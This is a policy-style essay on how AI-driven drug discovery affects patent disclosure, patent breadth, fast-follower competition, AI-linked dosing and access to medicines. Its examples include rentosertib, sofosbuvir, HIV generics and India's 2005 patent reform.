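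Outsiders would find it hard to apply special rules to AI-discovered drugs, because the patents seldom describe how the drugs were discovered. Rai's team identified 40 companies that rely heavily on AI for drug discovery and read their American patents on molecules, uses and formulations. Only 4 of the 135 patents in the set as of December 2023 mentioned AI. The patents on molecules generally identified a target that needed a drug and then a family of compounds that might act on it, without explaining how the companies found the compounds.

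Rai suggests that companies don't disclose their use of AI because they fear disclosure would invite challenges over inventorship and obviousness. Their comments to the USPTO support her. Several AI drug firms, including Generate Biomedicines, argued that how an invention was made is legally irrelevant and that examiners who knew might reject deserving applications.

Fear is probably not the whole explanation, since ordinary drug patents don't reveal much either. Rai looked at 50 of them, chosen at random, and found that they usually mentioned only the older molecules that chemists had altered. That was still more than most of the AI firms disclosed. IPKat suggests that companies may also have another motive, since describing their methods could reveal that they had infringed someone else's patent on an AI tool. Rai acknowledges that some firms in her sample may also have exaggerated their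 use of AI, since her team chose most of them based on their marketing.

Insilico described its AI in a journal but left it out of the patent that IPKat examined. Many AI drug firms have a reason to do the same, because they need to impress investors and partners without helping a future challenger. Sequeira and Tsang advise companies not to overstate AI's role in their publications. Leaving AI out of the patent offers little protection, however, since a generic maker can also read the company's marketing. Rai proposes that an applicant describe how it used AI and show enough human involvement, and that in return the examiner record that the inventorship is proper. Courts would treat that record as a defence against later challenges.

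### Drugs that companies drop

Roin (2009), in *Unpatentable Drugs and the Standards of Patentability*, described how companies abandon good molecules because they cannot patent them. He found that companies check whether a drug can be patented at least three times before they test it in people. Scientists drop unpatentable compounds when a project begins. Patent attorneys review the few that remain, then carry out a fuller audit shortly before trials. Companies may abandon a drug they cannot patent in the United States even if other countries would grant a patent, because about half of the industry's profits came from American sales.

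His evidence comes from interviews with industry insiders and academic researchers, and from chemistry textbooks. Nobody can count the lost drugs, since companies rarely announce what they have dropped, and many of those drugs would have failed in trials anyway. The best supporting case comes from the 1960s, when drug companies stopped screening compounds from federally funded research after a change in US government policy made them hard to patent. The companies resumed only when the policy changed again.

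Roin's most detailed example is weaker. The USPTO refused a patent on using finasteride, a drug for enlarged prostates, to prevent prostate cancer, because men already taking it would have received the benefit without knowing. The National Cancer Institute paid for a trial, which found almost 25% fewer cancers in men aged 55 and over, but few doctors prescribed the drug for this. Roin thought the delay might be costing thousands of lives. But doctors also worried that finasteride might increase the most aggressive tumours, and a later follow-up found no difference in overall survival. Roin himself doubted that industry would have paid for such a long trial even with a patent.

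AI could worsen the problem he described. A drug counts as obvious when chemists would have expected it to work, so the most promising molecules are the hardest to patent, and better prediction adds to their number. AI could also ease the problem, because a chemist who finds that one molecule is in the prior art can generate hundreds of alternatives. That would help when the molecule had appeared in a published list, but much less when it was obvious, since a model that makes one molecule obvious probably makes its close relatives obvious too.

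### What patients would gain or lose

The effect on patients depends largely on when the company learns that it has no valid patent. If a court strikes down the patent after approval, patients can only gain, because the trials are already finished. The hypothetical drug in the earlier timeline was approved in year 10, and its American patent was extended to year 24. Without the patent, generic makers could apply in year 15, when the basic regulatory exclusivity ends. Roin put the average FDA review of a generic at 16 months, so generics would arrive in about year 16, roughly eight years sooner than with the patent. Rentosertib is already in Phase 3, so a ruling against Insilico now would be less likely to stop its development than one before human testing.

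If the company sees the problem before trials begin, it may never run them. The executives Roin interviewed generally wanted at least ten years without generic competition. He also cites an economist's finding that only the best-selling tenth of new drugs could be expected to recoup average research costs within seven years. By those figures, an ordinary pill would usually be a poor investment if it had only five years of exclusivity plus the time needed to approve a copy. The ten years available in Europe might not change that, because companies put so much weight on American sales.

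Some unpatentable drugs would still reach patients. Roin's interviewees said the seven years of exclusivity for a rare-disease drug were sometimes enough, since those trials tend to be smaller and cheaper. The 12 years of exclusivity for an antibody would meet the ten-year threshold. A company that lost the compound patent could also rely on its weaker patents on doses, formulations or new uses, if its own scientists devised them.

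## How might AI change the number and reach of drug patents?

A drug patent is most likely to hold back other companies when its owner files early and claims a large family of molecules. AI makes both easier, since software can propose thousands of structures before chemists have made more than a handful. It also helps rivals find molecules that a published patent does not cover faster than they could before.

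### Patents on barely tested molecules

Companies usually file for a compound patent long before they know whether the drug works in people. Janet Freilich, a law professor at Boston University, and Arti Rai studied whether AI firms file with even less evidence than others. Patents on AI-discovered drugs seldom mention AI, so Freilich and Rai started from more than 100 companies that present themselves as AI drug developers and examined 77 of their granted compound patents. They paired each with a randomly chosen small-molecule patent from a company outside that group. Both patents in a pair came from the same law firm and from companies in the same size class at the US patent office, and their first filings were within two years of each other.

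*What Patents on AI-Derived Drugs Reveal* appeared in Science in 2025. Rose Hughes, who disagrees with its conclusions, sets out the main results in IPKat's *Are AI-discovered drug patents blocking innovation?* (2025):

| What the patents report | AI firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Any test in living animals | 23% | 47% |
| Any test of how the body absorbs, processes or tolerates the drug | 12% | 26% |
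| A specific formulation | 1% | 14% |
| Average number of compounds tested in animals | 0.8 | 3.1 |

Freilich and Rai worry that patents like these could leave good molecules undeveloped. Suppose a start-up patents a family of compounds in year 0 and later runs out of money. A larger company that wants to test one of them needs a licence. It can't get its own patent on the molecule, because the start-up's application already disclosed the structure. If it takes over in year 8 and trials and review take eight years, as in the earlier timeline for the invented drug, the drug reaches the market in year 16. With the American extension of about four and a half years, the company would have about eight and a half years of protected sales. The executives Roin interviewed generally wanted at least ten.

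The two also expect AI firms to struggle to find partners, since a large drug company usually wants more testing than these patents report.

Hughes thinks they have misunderstood how the industry uses patents. The law does not require animal data, and fewer than half of the ordinary patents in the study included any. Tests on human cells can be better evidence than tests on a mouse that lacks key features of the disease. A prospective partner examines all of a company's results, most of which may never appear in the patent. An AI firm also gains nothing by blocking a drug it hopes to sell.

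She is probably right about motive, but a company can block a drug without meaning to. The cancer molecule that Bristol returned to Schrödinger, for example, now needs a new partner. Early filing didn't cause that, but it would be harder to find a partner for a molecule in the same position if its patent had been filed several years too soon.

Hughes also argues that AI firms behave much like other young biotechs, which have long filed early to attract investors. The study's matching only partly answers this objection. The patent office treats most companies with up to 500 employees as one class, so a start-up with ten staff could be paired with an established firm that runs its own animal studies.

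Freilich and Rai acknowledge another weakness in the comparison group. Conventional companies use AI too, and they don't have to disclose it. If AI leads companies to test less before filing, some of the comparison patents would show the same effect, and the true gap would be wider than the measured one. If the gap comes from inexperience or lack of money, AI may have little to do with it. The study supports the conclusion that companies that market themselves on AI put less biological evidence in their patents, but it doesn't establish that they file earlier. To show that this harms patients, researchers would have to follow the compounds for years and find promising ones that nobody developed because of the patent.

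In *Patents on AI-Derived Drugs*, a follow-up in Nature Biotechnology, Freilich and Rai (2026) are more positive about the science. They see evidence of progress in the patents, along with new legal challenges.

Leaving results out of the first patent can also lead to more patents later. Hughes notes that toxicology and formulation data may contain further inventions, such as a dose or a type of tablet, which the company can claim in later applications. Other drug companies also do this. Durvasula and Ouellette, in *Beyond the Pharmaceutical Patent Arms Race*, report that the number of patents per drug has risen sharply over four decades, while the average time without generic competition has barely changed.

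AI drafting tools could increase the number of patents again by making each application cheaper. The patents in the *Science* study predate the spread of these tools. In *How Will AI Affect Patent Disclosures?*, Ouellette, Fang and Ouellette (2025) expect the tools to lead offices to grant more patents on poorly explained inventions. Hughes doubts that drug companies would file lists of random untested compounds, given what it costs to develop even one. That seems right for a company with a drug to sell, but less so for one that mainly needs a long list of patents to show investors.

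### Asking for better evidence

Rai would require applicants to show more to get a patent. American law already says that an invention must have a credible use, but in practice examiners use this rule to refuse little beyond perpetual motion machines and the like. The examiner has to show that the use is not credible, and applicants may describe experiments that nobody has run, provided they don't present them as completed.

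The patent office has raised this standard before. In the 1990s, automated sequencing let companies apply for patents on large numbers of gene fragments, often without knowing what the genes did. Researchers feared they would need a licence for each fragment before they could do useful work. In 1999 the office issued guidance that it would reject such speculative applications, and the Federal Circuit upheld the approach in 2005.

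Under Rai's standard, an applicant would have to persuade an ordinary scientist in the field that the invention is reliable, using test results, reasoning, a description of a sound method of discovery, or some combination of these. Animal studies would be optional, which answers much of Hughes's objection. Rai thinks Insilico's laboratory tests of rentosertib and the company's published account of its AI could be enough. The FDA is also developing public models that predict damage to organs such as the liver and heart, and a small company could cite their results instead of paying for animal tests.

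The main argument against the proposal is that start-ups need early patents. Rai cites research showing that a patent helps a young company raise venture capital, and that the first patent matters most. A start-up that can't file without evidence may be unable to raise the money to produce it. Examiners would also need more time for each application, and they have little to spare.

Filing later would not delay generics for a drug that is slow to develop. If the company behind the invented drug filed two years later, after its animal tests, protection would still end in year 24 in the United States and year 25 in Europe, because the extensions would be shorter. But a drug approved within about six years of its first filing, or about five in Europe, gets little or no extension, so filing two years later would keep generics out for up to two more years. This delay matters more as AI speeds up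 development.

A modest version of Rai's rule still seems worthwhile. Any serious drug project soon has laboratory results for at least a few compounds, so the rule would mostly affect structures that nobody has made or tested.

### Rivals that start from a published patent

Patent offices generally publish an application 18 months after the first filing, when the drug would still be in animal tests. Competitors can then read the structures and laboratory results, and usually work out the drug's target. They can use a good AI model to look for molecules that should bind to the same target but fall outside the application's claims, then make the best ones and apply for their own patents.

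Patent lawyers call such companies super-fast followers (Quinn, 2026, *Are Super-Fast Followers a Threat to Pharmaceutical Innovation?*). Quinn (2026) also warned in *The Patent Disclosure Trap* that AI could weaken the economic basis of drug discovery. The concern is that the first company pays to find out whether blocking a target helps patients, and a follower then shares the market before the first company has recovered its costs. If companies come to expect this, more of them may wait for others to try unproven targets.

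Chemists have long worked from one another's patents, and AI mainly shortens the laboratory stage. A follower working at Insilico's reported pace of 12 to 18 months would have a molecule ready for animal safety studies two and a half to three years after the first company filed its patent. After two years of animal tests, the molecule would enter Phase 1 about three years behind the first company's drug. The follower would have to run its own full set of trials, because a different molecule is a new drug. If those trials took as long as the first company's, the follower's drug would launch about three years after the first.

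Faster trials could remove even that lead. According to Fierce Biotech, a Stanford researcher published a paper in 2019 on CD24, a protein that helps tumours evade the immune system. Pheast Therapeutics, the American company built on his work, began its first human trial in April 2025. Antengene, based in Shanghai, had begun testing its own CD24 drug in people in 2023. The article does not attribute Antengene's lead to AI, but it reports estimates that Chinese biotechs recruit trial patients two to three times as fast as American ones, and that trials in China cost 50–60% less.

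It is less clear how well AI can design around a patent. FPA Patents' *Navigating the opportunities and risks of patenting AI designed drugs part 1* lists finding fast followers among the uses of generative tools, one of them from AstraZeneca. In *AI-driven molecular generation of not-patented pharmaceutical compounds using world open patent data*, Shimizu, Ohta and colleagues (2023) trained a model on about 250,000 compounds from drug patents and rewarded it for producing molecules that were not in a database of 10.7 million patented compounds. This was easy, since only 2.6% of the model's molecules were in the database even with random rewards. But the software checked only for exact matches. A patent on a family of compounds can cover millions that its owner never drew, so a molecule could pass the check and still infringe.

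The harder task is to find a molecule that works as well as the first drug but differs enough to avoid its patent. *AI-Designed Molecules in Drug Discovery, Structural Novelty Evaluation, and Implications*, a 2025 review of 71 AI-designed active compounds, found that models that learn from known binders produced molecules close to existing ones in 58% of cases. Freilich and Rai's *Using Patents to Assess the Novelty of AI-Generated Drugs* also reports a preliminary finding that the average AI-generated drug was no more novel than the conventional drugs they compared it with. Newer models may do better. A molecule close to the first drug may fall within that drug's patent claims. Even if it falls outside their wording, an American court can find infringement when the difference is insubstantial. Its developer may also have trouble getting a patent on it if the change was obvious.

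A competing drug that quickly follows the first often benefits patients, because it may work better, as zasocitinib did against Sotyktu, and because it gives insurers bargaining power. The longer-term danger is that some treatments will never be developed because the first company expects too short a lead. For now, a follower must repeat every trial, which a generic maker need not do. This gives the first company a lead, so the lawyers' alarm seems premature for most drugs. It is more justified for drugs with short trials, such as those for infections.

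The first company's defences could do more harm than the followers do. Before it files, a company can use the same software to find its drug's near relatives, then claim them too. Lawyers interviewed by Fierce Biotech recommend the broadest possible claims and extra patents on related ideas. One lawyer sometimes advises a cheap filing on a programme the company intends to drop, to mislead competitors. *Computer-aided drug discovery*, a 2026 review, reports that some companies already publish discoveries early so that no rival can patent them. Since companies seldom develop drugs they can't patent, this could deprive patients of a useful second drug.

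Some companies may avoid crowded fields. Foley & Lardner's *Patent analysis is increasingly shaping AI-driven target and drug candidate selection* (2026) explains that a team choosing between two plausible targets may prefer the one that offers stronger patents, even when the science behind the other is better.

### How broad a claim can be after Amgen v. Sanofi

A company cannot block competing drugs by claiming every molecule that does what its own drug does. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 2023 in *Amgen v. Sanofi*. Amgen's Repatha and Sanofi and Regeneron's Praluent are both antibodies that lower cholesterol by blocking a protein called PCSK9. Amgen's patents claimed all antibodies that bind to a particular region of PCSK9 and block it, and the Court held those claims invalid.

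Rai explains that the claims failed because a patent must enable other scientists to make and use everything it claims. Amgen had identified the sequences of 26 antibodies, but the claims might have covered millions more. It offered two ways of finding the others, but the court regarded these methods as little more than "research assignments" that would take painstaking experimentation. All nine justices held the claims invalid.

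The ruling mattered to patients because a trial judge had ordered Praluent off the American market in 2017, before an appeal court suspended the order. Both drugs stayed on sale, and their makers later cut American list prices by about 60%, partly because of competition and partly because insurers refused to pay the original prices.

Claims to small molecules usually describe a structure, but they can also be too broad. In 2019 the Federal Circuit upheld a decision to throw out a $2.5 billion jury award against Gilead over its hepatitis C drugs. The patent, owned by Idenix, covered treatment with a very large group of compounds but did not enable chemists to find the ones that worked.

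Venable's *AI and Enablement After Amgen v. Sanofi* (2025) examines whether using AI would help a patent meet the enablement requirement or expose it to new challenges. It could do either. If a model could reliably identify every antibody that blocks PCSK9, finding them would no longer take painstaking experimentation, and a claim like Amgen's might be valid. Rai reads the ruling as leaving room for this, since early inventors who work by trial and error would get narrow claims and later inventors who understand the underlying principles could get broader ones.

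This argument would be risky for a company, because if an ordinary scientist with AI could easily find the whole family, a challenger would argue that the family was obvious. The company's best answer would be that the model works only with the data in the patent, which courts consider when they judge enablement but must ignore when they judge obviousness.

The ruling also does little about speculative patents that claim specific structures. An AI firm could list 10,000 antibody sequences and suggest a use for them. Rai notes that such claims would generally pass the disclosure rules if scientists could make the molecules, even if few would ever be useful as drugs. Her tougher evidence standard is meant to address this gap.

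### Drugs that need an AI tool

AI could also extend a company's control after the compound patent expires. Panagopoulos, Sideri and Cohen (2026), in *Innovation and policy challenges of AI–drug hybrids*, report a trend in patent applications towards linking drugs and AI so tightly that the drugs "could be effectively unusable without the AI".

This is most likely to happen with dosing. A company might test a cancer drug whose safe dose varies widely between patients, using a model that sets each patient's dose from daily blood tests. The approved instructions would then tell doctors to use that model. When the compound patent expired, a generic maker could copy the pill but not the model. American law generally requires a generic to carry the same instructions as the original. The generic maker may leave out a use that is still under patent, but not if the omission makes the drug less safe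 for the remaining uses. The company would have to license the model or build another and show that it works as well.

Patent law offers some protection against this. In *Mayo v. Prometheus* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down patents on adjusting a drug's dose according to the level of its by-products in the blood, because the link between those levels and the right dose was a law of nature. Companies have since had more success with claims that also require the doctor to give a specific dose. In 2018, the Federal Circuit upheld such a claim for a schizophrenia drug whose dose depends on the patient's genes.

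In a December 2024 case about inhalers, the appeals court also ruled that a company can't list a patent with the FDA if the patent covers only the device and not the drug. A patent on dosing software alone would probably fail the same test, so suing over it would not trigger the 30-month hold on a generic's approval. A patent on treating patients with the drug at doses chosen by the software might qualify for listing.

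Secrecy could be a bigger obstacle than patents, because a company does not have to publish its trained model or the patient data used to train it, and a trade secret has no expiry date.

There is little sign of the problem in drugs already on sale, and companies often patent products they never make. In 2017 the FDA approved Abilify MyCite, a schizophrenia pill with a sensor that signals a phone app when the patient has swallowed it. Generics of the ordinary pill had been available since 2015, and the app did not affect them because the drug works without it. A drug tested only with AI dosing would be different, but regulators could ask its maker to test a simple dosing table too, which a generic could then include in its instructions.

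## How much do patents limit access to medicines today?

How much patents limit access to medicines varies a great deal with the drug and the country. Some people go without a drug because one company controls its price. Others would go without it at almost any price because they haven't been diagnosed, no clinic near them stocks it, or no company has applied to sell it in their country. Economists have studied both problems using drugs discovered without AI.

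### Why a sole seller charges more than cost

The drug in the earlier royalty example costs $500 a year to make, and nobody buys it at $20,000. Suppose 100,000 people have the disease. At the most profitable price, $10,250, 48,750 of them buy the drug and the company earns about $475 million above its production costs. If it cut the price by $1,000, another 5,000 people would buy the drug. But the company would earn $1,000 less from everyone who would have paid the higher price, and its total earnings would fall by $5 million.

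With many sellers, competition would push the price towards $500, and 97,500 people would buy the drug. Exclusivity therefore prices out 48,750 people who would have paid more than it costs to make their pills. The company would answer that $500 a year does not pay for research, which is the main argument for exclusivity.

In a poorer country where nobody can pay more than $1,000, the most profitable price would be $750. A quarter of patients would buy the drug at that price, compared with half at $500. The company may not offer even the $750 price, because other governments might demand it too, or traders might resell the cheap pills abroad. If it charges $10,250 everywhere, nobody in the poorer country gets the drug.

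Because insured patients pay only part of a drug's price, companies can charge more, and insurers often respond by restricting who gets the drug. Frakes and Wasserman (2026), in *Unveiling the Patent Landscape of Biologic Drugs*, describe the case of Donnette Smith, an American born with a heart defect. Her cardiologist thought a new cholesterol drug could help her, but her insurer did not cover it and she could not afford to pay $14,000 a year. Launch prices of American drugs rose by 20% a year between 2008 and 2021, according to *Global mechanisms to improve affordability of high-priced medicines*, and some medicines now cost more than $150,000 a year.

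### What happens to prices when copies arrive

The best American figures come from a 2019 paper by two FDA economists, Conrad and Lutter. *Generic Competition and Drug Prices* covers 181 drug products that first faced a generic between 2015 and 2017, and compares the generic price with the brand's price in the three months before the first generic arrived. The table gives the median generic price for every $100 that the brand had cost.

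| Generic makers | Price that manufacturers received | Price on pharmacies' invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $61.40 | $69.60 |
| 2 | $46.50 | $56.20 |
| 3 | $32.20 | $44.70 |
| 4 | $21.20 | $26.80 |
| 5 | $14.40 | $15.20 |
| 6 | $6.10 | $9.90 |
| 10 or more | $1.00 | $2.20 |

A single generic brings a useful discount, but prices fall steeply only when several makers compete. Competition is often weaker than that, with only one or two generic makers in 61% of the monthly observations. Large markets also attract more makers, so some of the price difference between the rows may reflect the kind of drug rather than the number of makers.

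Neither column counts the rebates that drug companies pay to insurers' purchasing agents. Brand-name companies usually pay more in rebates, so the real savings are probably smaller. Patients may not get the full saving either, because what they pay depends on their insurance. ASPE, the policy office of the US health department, reviewed earlier studies and reported that prices fell by 15–40% with three to five competitors and by 60–90% with ten or more.

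### HIV drugs

HIV treatment is the best-known case of generic copies widening access to a drug. In 2000, a year's supply of the standard three-drug combination cost $10,000 or more in rich countries, and fewer than a million people worldwide were taking such drugs. In February 2001, the Indian company Cipla offered a generic version to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 a year. Health programmes in poorer countries now pay less than $50 a year for a newer and better combination, and more than 30 million people are on treatment.

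Cipla could do this because India did not then grant patents on drug molecules. Since the 1970s India had protected only manufacturing processes, and according to *TRIPS, pharmaceutical patents, and generic competition in India*, Indian companies became skilled at working out how to make foreign drugs. They supplied much of the HIV treatment in sub-Saharan Africa.

Low prices for HIV drugs were not enough, because poorer countries also needed money to buy them. The Global Fund, which pays for treatment in these countries, began in 2002, and the United States started its own large programme the following year. But donors could hardly have paid the old price of $10,000 per person a year. At that price, treating 30 million people would cost $300 billion a year, compared with about $1.4 billion at $45 each.

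India began granting patents on molecules in 2005, so its companies now usually need permission to copy newer HIV drugs, and they often get that permission through the Medicines Patent Pool. The least developed countries still do not have to grant drug patents. This exemption gives them limited help because most have no drug industry and depend on imports from countries where a patent can stop production.

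### Sofosbuvir

Sofosbuvir, which Gilead launched in the United States in December 2013, is a clear recent case of a price keeping people from a cure. Combined with other drugs, it clears the hepatitis C virus in more than 90% of patients, usually within 12 weeks. Its American list price was $84,000 a course. A generic company could sell a course at a profit for $150 to $300, according to *Profits First, Health Second*, so the list price was at least 280 times what generic competitors might have charged.

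The price of sofosbuvir kept it from many Americans already diagnosed with hepatitis C. State Medicaid programmes, which insure people on low incomes, often covered it only for patients with advanced liver damage. A Senate investigation found that the programmes spent more than $1 billion on the drug in 2014 but treated fewer than 3% of their members who had the disease.

In poorer markets, Gilead instead licensed generic makers and set a price of $900 for about 90 developing countries. Duggan, Garthwaite and Goyal (2016), in *The Market Impacts of Pharmaceutical Product Patents in Developing Countries*, suggest that Gilead may have feared compulsory licences. Even $900 was at least three times the price at which a generic company could have made a profit.

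Many people with hepatitis C still went untreated after prices fell. AbbVie launched a rival course in 2017 at a list price of $26,400, and some American states later negotiated flat subscription payments for unlimited supplies. But by 2022 only about a third of Americans diagnosed with the disease over the previous decade had been cured. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that 50 million people worldwide had hepatitis C that year. It also estimated that 36% of those infected between 2015 and 2022 had been diagnosed and 20% had been treated, which means that most of those who went untreated had not been diagnosed.

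In Egypt, local manufacturers brought the price of a course of hepatitis C treatment below $100. The government then screened about 50 million people in seven months, and the country has now treated more than four million. Screening on that scale would have made little sense at $84,000 a course, since the government could not have treated the people it found. A high price can therefore cause some of the missing diagnoses that people cite as a separate barrier.

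### India after 2005

India is the best place to study the effect of introducing drug patents, because it had a large generic industry before it had to grant them. The World Trade Organization's TRIPS agreement required members to offer 20-year patents on drugs, and India did so in 2005, when its transition period ended.

Economists had expected serious harm. In *Estimating the Effects of Global Patent Protection in Pharmaceuticals*, Chaudhuri, Goldberg and Jia used sales of one family of antibiotics to estimate how Indian buyers would respond if patents removed all the domestic versions. With price regulation in place, India would have lost about $305 million a year, half of what it spent in 2000 on the broader class of antibiotics that includes this family. Domestic manufacturers would have lost $50 million of that in profits, and patients would have borne most of the rest. Foreign companies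 would have gained only $19.6 million. Without price controls, the economists predicted, prices in this family would rise by 100–400%.

Patents in India raised drug prices much less than expected. Duggan and colleagues followed sales of about 1,000 molecules from 2003 to 2011, by which time around a third had an Indian patent. Companies could not easily predict when or whether the patent office would grant one, so the economists could compare each molecule's price before and after the grant with the prices of other molecules over the same period. Prices rose by an average of about 3%, and the economists could rule out an average rise of more than 5.3%. Prices of newer drugs, those first approved in the United States between 1996 and 2004, rose by about 6%. The average number of companies selling a patented molecule hardly changed, from 14.6 in early 2006 to 14.7 in early 2011.

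The main reason is probably that India let companies already selling copies continue if they paid the patent owner a reasonable royalty. Price controls may also have restrained companies, as may the government's power to issue compulsory licences, which it seldom used. Enforcement may have been weak as well. The forecast had wrongly assumed that every domestic version would disappear.

These results are weak evidence about drugs launched after 2005, which would have a patent before any Indian company could copy them. The closest comparison is with molecules that had only one seller in 2005, where prices rose by about 20%. That figure probably understates the effect, because a company with no competitors can charge a high price even before it gets a patent. The 20% therefore reflects the benefit of keeping out future rivals, rather than the difference between a monopoly price and the price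 that several generic makers would have charged.

The small price rises also meant small rewards for companies, and Duggan and colleagues found little sign that companies brought new molecules to India any faster after the reform.

### Patents can bring a drug to a country sooner

Many drugs are never sold in some countries at any price. *Patents and the Global Diffusion of New Drugs*, by Cockburn, Lanjouw and Schankerman, tracked 642 new drugs across 76 countries between 1983 and 2002, counting launches by both originators and copiers. Of these drugs, 39% had reached ten or fewer countries. It took two years for a quarter of new drugs to reach the average high-income country and nine years to reach the average low-income one. Lovastatin, a leading cholesterol drug, reached Egypt 12 years after its American approval.

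This is because the first company to sell a drug in a market may have to run local trials, register the drug, set up distribution, teach doctors about it and persuade insurers to cover it. This work costs an originator and a generic maker about the same. If others can copy the drug as soon as the first company has done the work, they benefit from its spending and compete away its profit, so perhaps no company goes first.

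Cockburn and colleagues estimated that moving from no patents on molecules to a term of 18 years or more cut the delay before a drug's launch by about 55%. Patents lasting 12 years or less made little difference, probably because trials and approval used up most of the term. Strict price controls lengthened the delay by about 25%. The effects held in poor and middle-income countries as well as rich ones. Countries that adopt strong patents may differ in other ways, but the estimates grew when the economists tried to correct for this.

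An earlier launch does not always give patients earlier access. If a drug arrives five years sooner at a price that only the richest tenth of patients can pay, the rest gain nothing until copies appear. Cockburn and colleagues measured only when drugs went on sale, but they cite a study by Kyle and Qian of drug sales in 59 countries. In that study, patented drugs cost modestly more than unpatented ones and sold in larger quantities, perhaps because their owners spent more on promotion. These findings are some evidence that ordinary patients benefit from earlier launches.

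India may be a special case. It had a large market and companies that could copy a drug quickly, so it depended less on foreign originators to introduce new drugs. A small country without such an industry probably has more to gain from giving the first seller some protection. A few years of exclusivity starting at registration would also repay the cost of opening the market, so the protection need not be a 20-year patent.

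### More patents, but not more years

The number of patents on a drug is a poor measure of how long patients wait for a generic. Durvasula and Ouellette examined small-molecule drugs that the FDA approved between 1985 and 2014, using the Orange Book, the agency's public register of drug patents. The median drug went from one patent with 15 claims among 1990 approvals to seven patents with 141 claims among 2014 approvals. The average time without a generic stayed about the same, and if anything fell slightly.

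Two lung drugs illustrate the change. The FDA approved the asthma drug Singulair in 1998 with one patent, and generics arrived when it expired 14 years later. In 2014, the FDA approved Esbriet for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, the disease that Insilico hopes to treat with rentosertib. Esbriet eventually had 20 patents, which on paper protected it for nearly 19 years. Generic makers challenged them, and the first generic went on sale eight years after approval.

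As the number of drug patents has grown, challenges to them have become more common. Among drugs approved from 1985 to 1987, 22% faced at least one patent challenge, compared with 55% of those approved from 2000 to 2002. Many patents seem to be worth little to their owners. Companies let nearly half of the patents in the Orange Book lapse early, although renewing one for its full term costs a large company less than $15,000 in fees. Durvasula and Ouellette describe the result as an arms race that mostly benefits lawyers, and estimate that litigation costs roughly $2 billion to $4 billion a year.

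The average length of exclusivity has been stable, but it varies widely between drugs. Sixty drugs had more than 20 years of exclusivity, and 121 had less than seven. The study may also miss some of the delay before generics reach the market, because it ends a drug's exclusivity when the FDA approves a generic, and some generics launch later. It covers only drugs whose ingredients the FDA had never approved before, so it misses cases where a company moves patients to a newly patented version of an old drug.

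Patents seem to delay competition longer for biologics than for small-molecule drugs. Frakes and Wasserman found more than 11,500 pairings of a patent or application with one of 515 approved biologics, an average of 22.8 per biologic, compared with 3.8 per small-molecule drug. Part of the gap exists because companies don't list manufacturing patents in the Orange Book, though Frakes and Wasserman doubt that this explains much of it.

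Frakes and Wasserman also looked at the 20 biologics for which the FDA had approved a biosimilar, and estimated that these drugs went an average of 18.6 years without competition, compared with the usual estimate of 13 to 14 for small molecules. The time ranged from 13 years for Eylea, an eye drug, to 29 for Epogen, which treats anaemia. Twenty drugs is a small sample, and some had been on sale for many years before Congress created a simpler route for approving biosimilars in 2010, so drug law as well as patents contributed to their long periods without competition. But most biologics still have no approved biosimilar, so Frakes and Wasserman think the true average is probably higher.

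Biologics make up about 2% of American prescriptions but nearly half of drug spending after discounts, so a few extra years of patent protection matter a lot to insurers. GB-0895, Generate Biomedicines' asthma antibody, would be in this group if approved.

### Barriers that would remain without a patent

Poor patients often struggle to get drugs that have no patent. *Prices and Affordability of Essential Medicines* compares the 2022 prices of 549 medicines in 72 markets. Prices in poorer countries were lower in dollars but higher after adjusting for local purchasing power. Most drugs on the WHO's list of essential medicines are old enough that their patents have expired, so patents cannot explain most of this difference. Small orders, import costs, shop markups and a lack of competing suppliers probably explain more.

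Manufacturing is a larger obstacle for some drugs than for others. Many companies can copy a pill, but biologics are harder to copy because they are made in living cells and vary slightly between batches. Developing a close copy, called a biosimilar, costs $100 million to $200 million, and biosimilars typically launch at 10–50% below the original's price. Ending a patent on an antibody would therefore save money, but the price would fall by much less than the 99% seen for some pills. Even simple drugs can lack generics if the market is small. The FDA keeps a list of drugs that have no approved generic even though their patents and exclusivity have expired.

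Insurance matters most in the United States. In 2021, 8.2% of Americans aged 18 to 64 who took prescription drugs, or 9.2 million people, said they had not taken them as prescribed because of cost. Not all of them were paying for patented drugs, since about nine in ten American prescriptions are for generics. Patients without insurance can struggle to pay even for old drugs, and good insurance may cover most of the price of a new one.

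Health systems affect how quickly drugs reach a country as well as whether patients can use them. Cockburn and colleagues found that companies launched new drugs much faster in countries that had adopted the WHO's essential medicines list and had a national list of drugs eligible for public funding. A government can adopt both policies without changing its patent law.

### Where exclusivity is the main barrier

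Exclusivity does the most harm when a drug is cheap to make, easy to copy, and much better than older alternatives, and when ordinary clinics can diagnose the disease it treats. Sofosbuvir met most of these conditions. A patent matters less for a complex biologic that few companies can copy, or for a pill that treats a disease its patients have never been tested for.

Patients in middle-income countries are often the most exposed to patent barriers. These countries have clinics and generic manufacturers but not the budgets of rich countries. *Profits First, Health Second* reports that companies often exclude them from the lower prices they offer poorer countries, even where much of the population is poor. Many also don't qualify for donors' help, according to *Evaluating the corporate social responsibility agenda for high-cost novel therapies*. For example, *Patents over 'technologies' related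 to how we treat, use, and modify the human body* reports that Gavi, the alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, negotiated a very low price for the vaccine against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of childhood pneumonia, but many middle-income countries cannot buy at that price. Because vaccines are hard to copy, patents are only part of the problem for them, but patents could be nearly all of the problem for a pill.

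A smaller group in rich countries is in the same position, including Americans without adequate insurance and people who depend on public programmes with fixed budgets, as the Medicaid patients with hepatitis C did. A patent is seldom the main barrier for well-insured patients, or in the poorest countries when the patent owner has licensed generic makers and donors pay for the drug. In those countries, a lack of tests, clinics and staff usually matters more.

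The wait for generics also matters more for some diseases than others. Someone with psoriasis who cannot afford zasocitinib can use older treatments in the meantime, although those may work less well. People with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis typically live three to five years after diagnosis. If rentosertib proved effective and no generic appeared for 14 years, nearly everyone who had the disease at launch and could not afford the drug would die before then.

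## How much protection does drug research need if AI makes discovery cheaper?

The usual defence of long exclusivity is that nobody would pay for trials without it. Rai notes that this defence assumes inventing costs much more than copying, so a large enough fall in the cost of inventing would undermine it. She doesn't expect that to happen in every field soon. Whether it happens for drugs depends on how much of the total cost AI can remove.

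### What a new drug costs

The best-known estimate comes from DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016), in *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*. They surveyed ten drug companies about 106 compounds and put the average cost of an approved drug at $2,558 million in 2013 dollars. That figure includes spending on compounds that failed and the cost of capital, which is the return investors could have earned elsewhere. The economists set this return at 10.5% a year above inflation, so a dollar spent ten years before approval counts as $2.71. Of the $2,558 million, $1,395 million was cash spending and the rest was the cost of capital.

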